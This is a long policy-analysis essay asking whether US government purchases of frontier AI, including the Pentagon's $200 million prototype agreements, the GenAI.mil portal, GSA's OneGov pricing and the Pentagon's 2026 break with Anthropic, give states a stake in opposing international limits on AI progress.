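# Government purchases of frontier AI and whether they make states oppose limits on AI progress

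## What buying frontier AI means and what a limit on AI progress would be

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Since 2025 governments, especially the United States, have become large customers of these companies. Over the same period, researchers, legislators and some of the companies' chief executives have proposed slowing the models' improvement. Buying frontier models might give a government a reason to oppose such proposals when it deals with other states.

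Capability growth means the improvement of successive frontier models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how inspectors might police a ban on some kinds of AI research, lists three main drivers of this growth: computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Scaling means using more compute, and it looks worthwhile because of regularities called scaling laws. These laws relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, which falls by a roughly constant fraction with each tenfold increase in compute. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes them more loosely in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive abilities as computing power rises. The technical laws do not predict how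 much useful ability a given fall in error brings.

### How a government buys a model

A government usually pays for access to a model on a supplier's or cloud company's computers rather than owning a copy. The supplier releases a better model every few months.

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) often starts a purchase with a prototype agreement, formally an "other transaction agreement", and it used this form for its 2025 deals with frontier AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) describes these agreements as generally exempt from federal procurement law. Officials write the terms of each one. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits the government for Congress, this flexibility may attract companies that would not otherwise work with the Pentagon, but with weaker oversight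 of their costs. GAO found that many buyers therefore switch to standard contracts when production begins. A supplier that won a prototype agreement in open competition and completed the project can receive the production contract without competing again, according to the *Contracting Cone*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's school for its buyers.

News reports on such agreements usually give the contract ceiling, the most the contract may pay out. If the ceiling is $100 million and the government orders $3 million of work, it has bought $3 million of AI.

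Civilian agencies mostly use a government-wide licence, a single agreement that lets every agency buy a product on the same terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole federal government, negotiates these licences under a programme named OneGov. In August 2025 it offered OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), and six days later it announced Anthropic's Claude for all three branches of government at the same price (GSA, 2025). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Claude licence came with "continuous updates as new capabilities are released", so agencies were buying access to later models as well as the current one.

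The $1 offers were introductory. Under the agreement that took effect in October 2026, GSA gets OpenAI's models for 27 months at half price per token (the fragment of text by which suppliers bill), with no minimum order or spending commitment. GSA's *Buy SI* page lists current prices. Google's licence still costs each agency $0.47, and Anthropic's has a 40% discount until January 2029. "SI" is short for "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use that term in place of "AI". Elsewhere the word typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the products on the page are ordinary commercial models.

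Prices like these are poor evidence of how much a government relies on AI. A $1 licence may go unused, or an office may have reorganised its work around it.

An agency also needs a security authorisation before it can put its data into a cloud service. FedRAMP is the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services, and an "authority to operate" is an agency's formal acceptance of the risk of running a particular system. GSA requires suppliers to hold a FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting one, and advises agencies to reuse approvals granted by other agencies, which favours suppliers that already have approvals.

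### Three kinds of limit

A limit on capability growth is any rule or agreement that would slow, cap or pause the improvement of frontier models. Three kinds are under discussion, and some would burden a purchasing government considerably more than others.

The most drastic limit is a cap on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have ruled it out. Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, would reach the monitoring threshold in around a week. The treaty would also ban further training beyond 10^23 FLOP for models that predate it, since developers could otherwise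 keep improving them.

Other proposals set the threshold elsewhere, as high as 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and asked where enforcement would fail first. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips in declared facilities, track every new chip from the factory, and find any facility that a state had hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are technically feasible, largely because so few companies can make advanced chips. Finding hidden facilities gets harder as the threshold falls, because satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A compute cap also doesn't directly limit progress in algorithms. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, the cap has to come down or the treaty has to restrict research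 too. Scher and colleagues' draft does both for this reason.

An agreed slowdown is vaguer and has more powerful supporters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The four biggest AI labs had all endorsed the call by the end of that day, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, limits on the rate of progress that companies in democratic countries would agree among themselves, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei distinguishes this "pacing" from a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own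 successors, but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Pacing still counts as a limit because models would improve more slowly than they otherwise would, though outside evaluators alone would not count as one. There is no agreed unit for the pace of AI progress, so a treaty to slow it would be harder to write than a compute cap. Amodei also concedes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support, so a government could obstruct a slowdown that all its suppliers wanted.

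Of the three limits, government approval before release is the mildest for a buyer. Amodei proposed in June 2026 that a qualified third party should test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A bill before the US Congress, the MONITOR Act, would require approval for advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Such a system holds back a finished model, but it need not stop the company from training a better one. In principle, the government could also use a model it had not yet cleared for the public, so a state could consistently require approval at home while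 opposing a compute cap abroad.

Rules on use constrain what a buyer may do with a model without limiting how capable models become. For example, Amodei also wants fully autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders and legislation. A government that rejects such a rule may only want to keep its armed forces unrestricted, so the refusal is little evidence about its attitude to capability growth. Export controls on chips are harder to classify because they do slow AI progress, but the progress they slow is a rival's. A state can favour them while opposing any limit on its own suppliers. The argument here concerns limits that would bind the buyer's own side.

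### Where states could argue about limits

The UN General Assembly is the widest forum. Its resolutions on such matters are not binding, but its recorded votes make each state's position public. Heads of government also use its annual debate to announce policy, as Trump did in the same week as the rebranding reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, end in declarations that governments can choose whether to sign. In US-led coalitions, Washington chooses the partners and most of the agenda, so a proposal it dislikes may never come up. Weapons talks, chiefly those in Geneva on autonomous weapons, deal mainly with rules on use. Washington and Beijing also hold direct talks, in which the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes. A hotline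 would not limit AI progress, but a cap would need to include both countries to achieve much.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that purchases turn governments against limits breaks down into five steps:

1. Governments buy frontier AI on a significant scale.
2. They come to depend on it. Dependence here is the loss a buyer would suffer, in time, money and function, if a supplier or the whole class of products disappeared.
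3. That dependence gives them a stake in growth, meaning an interest in models becoming better, and not only an interest in keeping the models they have.
4. The stake reaches the people who set foreign policy, who are mostly not the people who use or buy the software.
5. Those people then argue against limits in international forums.

The argument requires all five premises to be true, so it is weaker than the plausibility of each one suggests. If the first premise is certain and each of the other four has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 41%. These numbers are only illustrative, but even conclusive evidence for the first premise, which is the easiest to collect evidence for, is not enough to establish the conclusion.

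The argument depends heavily on the third premise. An office that depends on today's model wants that model to stay available, and a cap that froze AI at its present level would let the office keep using it. The fifth premise has a different weakness, because governments may well argue against limits for reasons unrelated to what they buy.

### Other reasons to oppose a limit

Four alternative explanations seem serious. The first is rivalry with China. A government may fear that a limit would hand the lead to a competitor, or that the competitor would cheat. The second fear is reasonable because hidden data centres are hard to find. One need not buy AI to think this way. Amodei, who sells it, rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

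Prior ideology is another reason a state might oppose limits on AI progress. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the US vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A government with that outlook would probably resist international limits even if its agencies had never bought an AI licence. A state might also oppose limits because it hopes AI will bring economic growth. That hope depends on what AI might do for the whole economy and hardly at all on what it does for the civil service. The last reason is lobbying by suppliers, though suppliers disagree among themselves. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split over the idea of a coordinated slowdown.

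These causes can act together, and they can also lead governments to buy AI. A government that thinks AI will decide its contest with China has reason to buy a lot of it and to oppose limits on it. Purchases and opposition would then rise together without either causing the other.

Four kinds of evidence could help tell the explanations apart: timing, comparisons between states, the reasons officials give, and what a government does when its suppliers disagree with it. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

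| Main cause | When opposition starts or hardens | Which states oppose limits | Reasons officials give | If suppliers ask for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | After agencies adopt the models | Heavy buyers, even those with no AI industry | Harm to the state's own work | Government resists |
| Rivalry with China | As Chinese models catch up | China's rivals, whether or not they buy | The military or technical lead | Government resists unless China joins |
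| Prior ideology | When a new government takes office | States whose leaders dislike regulation | Freedom to innovate, sovereignty | Government resists |
| Hopes of growth | As forecasts of gains rise | States that expect large gains | Jobs and productivity | Government hesitates |
| Supplier lobbying | When suppliers campaign | States where suppliers have influence | The suppliers' own arguments | Government gives way |

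The simplest test is timing. If a government opposed limits on AI progress before it bought any frontier AI, the purchases did not create its opposition. They may have hardened it, but that is difficult to detect in a government that was already opposed. Comparing states is probably the most informative test. A good case would be a state that buys heavily, has no frontier company of its own and doesn't claim to lead in AI, because most of the other explanations for opposing limits are weak there.

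The reasons officials give for their positions deserve less weight. An official who fears losing a useful tool has a strong incentive to talk about national security instead, so not mentioning procurement is little evidence that it didn't matter. An open appeal to the government's own need for better models would be more informative.

The last column separates lobbying from the other explanations but does little else. When Amodei and the heads of rival companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump spoke of "very negative forces" behind exaggerated worries, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Later that month the White House reached an accord with the industry. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". This response is hard to reconcile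 with a government that simply repeats what its suppliers tell it, although the accord also backed steps similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei had asked for. Ideology and rivalry with China would explain the response as well as a stake in growth would. A sharper test would be a case in which a supplier held back a finished model on safety grounds while its government customer pressed for delivery.

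## What US defence and civilian agencies have bought since 2025

Whether governments buy frontier AI "on a significant scale" depends on the measure, because traceable spending is small but the number of people with access is very large. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements drew the most attention, and a lawsuit has since led to partial disclosure of their documents.

### Four agreements with a $200 million ceiling

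In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a prototype agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Four weeks later its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced three more, with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to the same amount (CDAO, 2025).

The four agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million, the figure used in headlines, but the Pentagon legally committed itself to pay only about $8 million at the start, or 1% of that ceiling. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* lists $1,999,998 obligated to OpenAI at the time of the award, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* lists the same amount for each of the other three companies. (The July notice lists one of them as "AIQ Phase LLC", presumably xAI, since it is the only winner not otherwise accounted for.) The Pentagon would pay the full $800 million only if it exercised every option on all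 four agreements, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out.

The best public evidence on whether the Defense Department exercised its options is HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the entry for the OpenAI agreement in a commercial copy of federal contract data. On 31 March 2026 the total obligated was still $2.0 million. An amendment had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the award's potential value by one dollar. The entry for Anthropic, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, also shows $2.0 million, but it was last updated in August 2025 and doesn't cover anything later.

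The $2 million figure for OpenAI is odd because by the end of March the company and the Pentagon had already agreed to extend the work to classified networks. The data may lag, the Pentagon may not yet have funded the extension, or it may pay for classified work through another channel, so the figure is best read as a minimum for what OpenAI has received. Other parts of the military also buy separately. According to HigherGov, US Cyber Command signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" in October 2025 and obligated the full amount, more than had been committed under the better-known Pentagon agreement by the following spring.

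### What the companies had to deliver

The official notices describe the work only as "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for fighting and office work. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave slightly more detail, saying it wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps as well as answering questions.

The suppliers offered different things. Anthropic agreed to build working prototypes fine-tuned on defence data (trained further on it to handle military material better) and to help defence experts anticipate hostile uses of AI. OpenAI proposed uses including health care for service members and cyber defence. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reports that Google offered its own AI chips, a product for building agents, and "air-gapped" systems, which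 have no connection to the internet. The Pentagon therefore bought computing infrastructure and engineers' time as well as access to models.

The contract papers confirm this. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act and made them public through *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Government censors blacked out much of the text, including the descriptions of deliverables that later amendments added. The legible parts are mostly about the exchange of information.

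All four companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models and to brief it on how those models perform, likely future applications, and where frontier AI is heading. They would comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and their engineers and policy staff would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI. In return, the companies could receive test datasets built around military tasks and briefings on missions, threats and plans. The stated hope was "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

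That phrase is the closest the papers come to showing the Pentagon paying for better models. Feedback from intelligence analysts and a set of military test questions can make a model better at military work, but they don't drive the general improvement from one frontier model to the next, which takes far more computing power than $2 million can buy.

The companies also had to give the Pentagon "risk forecasting", predictions of the dangers their own next models might bring, to help it avoid strategic surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that such forecasts have included little evidence and have tended to emphasise risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race. She sees a conflict of interest in letting suppliers report on the risks of their own products.

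Her objection also implies, though she did not say so, that purchases could give suppliers influence over officials' views, which is a different mechanism from dependence. Under these agreements, the officials who decide how much AI the Pentagon needs get some of their forecasts from the companies selling it. If those officials later argue that AI must keep advancing, they may have got that view from the suppliers' briefings and not from using the product. The briefings could also make officials warier of further advances, since an honest forecast of what the next model might do could alarm them.

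A reported contract clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates" drew more attention than all of this. A language model "refuses" when it declines a request, usually because its developer trained it to avoid some kinds of harm. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the clause appeared in a version of the OpenAI contract labelled P00003. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, recorded OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the clause stayed in the contract. OpenAI says the version with the clause was an early draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

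The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, told the reporters to disregard that confirmation. It is still unclear what OpenAI signed, but the document fairly clearly shows what the Pentagon asked for, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording.

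But the clause is weak evidence on the question of limits on AI progress, whichever side is right, because it concerns how a model is used, and making a model refuse less does not make it more capable.

### From prototypes to working networks

In 2026 these prototype agreements led, as intended, to tools that people used. Claude was running on classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, before Anthropic had its own agreement with the Pentagon. In early 2026 the Pentagon negotiated with all four companies to put their models on classified networks directly. Anthropic broke with the Pentagon over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the other three companies went ahead.

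OpenAI reportedly finalised its deal on 27 February, in a process that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". An amendment of that date commits the company to place its own engineers inside the military to help staff use the system, a service that software licences do not normally include. It also allows the engineers to be deployed to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations.

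DW reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a startup that builds open models. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* added an eighth, Oracle. Several of these companies mainly supply chips or rented computers rather than frontier models. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay each company, and an official told reporters that some of them had an agreement but not yet a formal contract, according to the Miami Herald.

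Far more people use the unclassified service, GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched on 9 December 2025. The portal gives some three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini was the only one at first. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for "Impact Level 5", the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. People use them mostly for routine work such as planning documents, logistics, policy papers and travel forms.

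The Pentagon promoted GenAI.mil heavily. On launch day a pop-up on staff computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and people in at least one army office wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to Fortune (2026). Adoption was still quick. The Pentagon estimated that about 80,000 of its people used generative AI before the portal. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported a million unique users after two months. CDAO put the total at more than 1.6 million after six months, and in September James Mazol, a senior research official, put it at 1.7 million.

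These totals count everyone who has ever used the service, which is a generous measure of use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gives totals of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by May. That is about 44 prompts per user in the five and a half months since launch, or roughly two a week. Many people had joined late, so the rate for active users was higher, but the typical user in the spring probably used the service only occasionally.

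Officials have at times claimed much higher use. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Three months later, Mazol estimated that there were about half a million near-daily users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). In the same week as Mazol's speech, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than the total Mazol gave for the whole life of the service. The weekly figure and Mazol's total cannot both be right unless officials were counting different things.

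Half a million is the most useful of these numbers because it is the least flattering one a Pentagon official has volunteered, and it covers people who seem to use AI for their jobs almost every day. Less than a year after launch, they made up about one in six of the workforce. Mazol also said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top secret networks and its most restricted programmes.

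Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, told the same conference that he was worried about a shortage of computing power, both for the Pentagon and for industry generally: "We don't have the capacity." He wanted staff to choose models of the right size for each task, to hold down the cost of running them. Routine tasks such as travel forms do not always need the most capable model.

### OneGov, from one dollar to a meter

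Civilian agencies got frontier AI more cheaply, at nominal prices that GSA negotiated in August and September 2025. Meta supplied its Llama models free, and xAI charged 42 cents per agency, according to Fortune (2025). GSA kept the terms short so that no one model would dominate. xAI got the longest term, 18 months, and Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* (2025) reported that the xAI deal included a path to approval at higher security levels.

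| Supplier | First OneGov price per agency | Term or coverage | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | One year from August 2025, executive branch | Half price per token for 27 months from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1 | All three branches | 40% discount until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | Government-wide | Same price still on offer |
| xAI | $0.42 | Government-wide, until March 2027 | First term still running |

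Before August 2025, agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, through a GSA contract at $191 per user per year. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year under that contract, but paid $1 in total under OneGov and would still have paid $1 with 5,000 users (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). The OneGov deal also included 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models, introductory training and a user community, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025).

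OpenAI subsidised the government that year, because a dollar per agency does not cover the electricity and chip time needed to run its models. It presumably expected to earn the money back later through users' habits, its reputation, or a paid contract.

The paid contract came in September 2026. Laura Stanton, the GSA official in charge of federal purchasing, said agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a long purchase, and that paying by use was "the next logical step" as they built AI into regular work. Until the end of 2028, agencies pay half price for each token they use, with no platform fee or minimum.

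Unlike a flat bill, a metered bill rises with use. If each person in the same 1,000-person agency uses tokens with an undiscounted price of $60 a year, the agency pays half the total, or $30,000. If use rises to $382 per person, the bill is $191,000, the same as before OneGov. The levels of use in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Arrangement | Use per person per year, at undiscounted prices | Annual bill for 1,000 people |
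|---|---|---|
| Old licence, $191 per user | Any | $191,000 |
| OneGov trial, $1 per agency | Any | $1 |
| Metered, light use | $60 | $30,000 |
| Metered, break-even with the old licence | $382 | $191,000 |
| Metered, heavy use | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |

The break-even point is about $32 a month of undiscounted use. Someone who asks for a few summaries a week will stay well below that. An agent that works through thousands of files unsupervised could pass it quickly, because it reads and writes far more text than a person types. The more an agency reorganises its work around AI, the more it will pay, and it will decide how far to reorganise after a year in which extra use cost nothing. Because there is no minimum spend, an agency can also leave without a penalty, at least formally.

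State, local and tribal governments can also buy under the agreement on the same terms, which makes about 23 million public employees eligible, by OpenAI's count. More than a million already have access. OpenAI's examples of how they use it are encouraging but not very solid. In one announcement, the company said employees in a Pennsylvania pilot saved about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, and in another it said 105.

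The same caution applies to GSA's claim, made when it announced the new deal, that its OneGov AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion and widened access to AI for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. GSA did not explain how it calculated the savings. They amount to $400 per employee, slightly more than two ChatGPT licences at the full price of $191 a year. Most likely, GSA valued the licences it made available at close to the old rates and subtracted the few dollars it paid.

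The $1.4 billion is a saving only if the government would otherwise have bought all those licences, and nothing suggests that it would have. If one counts only a million employees with access to ChatGPT, and assumes that agencies would have paid full price for each, the saving on that product is $191 million for the year. Counting only regular users would lower it further. Some products have no earlier price per user for comparison. Fortune found the Grok saving hard to calculate because xAI charges by output. The figure is a fair indication of how much the suppliers offered to give away, but a poor guide to what agencies used and an even poorer one to what they needed.

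### Whether this money pays for better models

The broadest count of federal AI spending gives a far bigger total. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, searched federal records for contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. They found 1,743 between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, and their potential value was $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it from the Pentagon.

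Part of the reported tenfold growth in obligations comes from a longer window, since the previous batch in the series covered about 20 months and this one covers about 30. The keyword search also picks up everything that an official labelled AI. Large established vendors dominate the total, and the companies that build frontier models are a small part of the list. Denford and colleagues conclude that the government is still experimenting. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) covers a narrower group of nine AI firms with recent CDAO awards or a large stake in a company that had one. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for these firms in the last fiscal year, which is under 1% of its budget and covers all of their defence work, not only the sale of models.

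The frontier agreements are small relative to the suppliers' revenue. A $200 million ceiling over two years averages at most $100 million a year. That would have been 1% of the $10 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reported in June 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic was on course for at least $18 billion that year, according to Fortune (2026), which would make the share about 0.6%. For Google the share is negligible. The industry is growing fast, so more recent revenue figures would almost certainly make these shares smaller.

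Capital spending makes the contrast sharper. OpenAI raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025. AiNews reported a $500 billion target for Stargate, OpenAI's January 2025 plan to build data centres in the United States. This target is not money already spent, but the four defence ceilings together equal only 0.16% of it, and the roughly $8 million that the Pentagon initially obligated equals about 0.0016%.

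The Pentagon has not disclosed the prices of the classified agreements, and they could exceed the 2025 ceilings. But a single supplier would need $1.8 billion a year from the government, eighteen times the annual ceiling, to reach even a tenth of the revenue that Anthropic expected for 2026. A cruder check is to assume that every dollar in the Brookings count went to frontier companies. They would then have received a little under $3 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the combined revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of that money demonstrably went to other recipients.

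The second is growth in metered use. If all 23 million eligible public employees used ChatGPT at the break-even level above, their employers would pay OpenAI about $4.4 billion a year. That would be a significant sum even for a frontier company, but current payments are far lower. State and local governments would also pay most of it, so it would give the federal government no particular financial tie to OpenAI.

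The money for the four agreements came from the Pentagon's research and development budget, but it paid for prototypes built on existing models. Private investors and commercial customers finance the training of new models, and they would continue to do so if every federal contract lapsed. The Pentagon's largest planned AI outlay is for its own supercomputers and data centres rather than models, and it has asked Congress for $29.5 billion for them in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop.

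Federal business can still be worth much more to a supplier than its price. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company's executives told a court that the decision could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by a market research firm, compared this with the Pentagon agreement's $200 million ceiling and concluded that the loss had to come from other sources, namely contractors dropping Claude to be safe, slower sales to other agencies and damage to the company's name. The executives had an interest in a large estimate because they were seeking relief from the court, but even a tenth of it would exceed what the agreement could have paid in a year. Banks, hospitals and defence contractors take government approvals and bans as evidence of whether a product is safe to buy.

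The first premise is therefore true if "scale" means people and access, but not if it means money. The government has invested hardly anything in these models, which rules out one simple version of the argument, that it opposes limits to protect an investment. A treaty that capped AI progress would cost the Treasury almost nothing in wasted contracts. Any larger loss would be to the work of the half a million people at the Pentagon who use the models nearly every day, and of the agencies now deciding how much metered AI to build into their operations.

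## How far the buyer depends on its suppliers

AI is popular at the Pentagon, where half a million people use it almost daily, but that number doesn't measure how much the department would lose without AI. Someone who uses ChatGPT to fill in travel forms would lose a few minutes a day. A headquarters that had rebuilt its intelligence analysis around a model and reassigned the analysts who used to do that work would lose far more, even if only fifty people there used the model.

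A buyer depends on one company if it would suffer from losing that company while the others carried on, and on frontier models as a class if it would suffer from losing all of them at once. A driver with four petrol stations nearby doesn't depend on any one of them, but may depend heavily on petrol. The argument that purchases turn governments against limits works only if governments depend on the class, because an international limit would apply to every supplier.

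Both kinds of dependence can be roughly measured by how long a switch would take, how much work it would disrupt, how good the substitutes are, and what the legal consequences of leaving would be. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 is the best test so far, because the department had to remove a model already in its classified systems.

### The legal cost of leaving

The federal government can legally end a supplier's contract at low cost. Standard federal contracts include a termination for convenience clause, which lets the government end a contract whenever that serves its interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The government pays for the work already done, with a reasonable profit on it, and for the costs of winding down. It does not pay the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work, which a private customer who broke a contract would usually owe.

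Suppose a company has a $10 million contract, has completed $3 million of the work and expects to make $1 million in profit on the rest. If the government terminates the contract for convenience, the company keeps the $3 million and recovers its winding-down costs, but loses the $1 million in expected profit. Courts seldom overturn such a decision unless officials acted in bad faith.

The Pentagon's prototype agreements fall outside most procurement law, so they do not automatically include the clause, but the parties usually add a similar right. The Pentagon could also let an agreement lapse by not exercising its options, and it had committed so little at the start that it had little to settle.

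The government can still depend heavily on a supplier in practice. If it stops paying, it has to rebuild any software that calls the old model, test the replacement, get security approval for it and retrain staff. These costs don't appear in any contract because the government doesn't owe them to the supplier.

Termination also ends only the government's own contract. Claude had reached the military largely through other companies' products, such as Palantir's, and cancelling Anthropic's agreement would not have changed those products. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to want a broader tool. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, contrasted the tool the Pentagon chose with an ordinary winding-down of the contract. TechNet and three other industry groups, writing to the appeals court as Industry Trade Associations (2026), complained that the Pentagon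 had bypassed its established contracting processes.

### The break with Anthropic

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives an undisputed chronology. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon worked under both limits, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

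In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei told the Pentagon's Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

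When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that excludes a supplier from defence work on security grounds. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. This second threat treated Claude as essential, even though the first treated it as a danger.

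Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws.

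Negotiations continued even then. On 4 March, two days after writing a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." The government also sought Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which the company announced in April for defensive cybersecurity. Within weeks Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports in the court record.

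These events suggest that Hegseth's department wanted the product but objected to the terms. Threats and insults during a negotiation are poor evidence of what either side believed. The six-month phase-out is better evidence because it had a real downside. Hegseth could have ordered the product switched off, but he let the military keep using it during a war, just after calling it a security risk.

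### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because the two designations rested on different laws. One used a power that Congress created in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage, and Anthropic challenged it in San Francisco. The other used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

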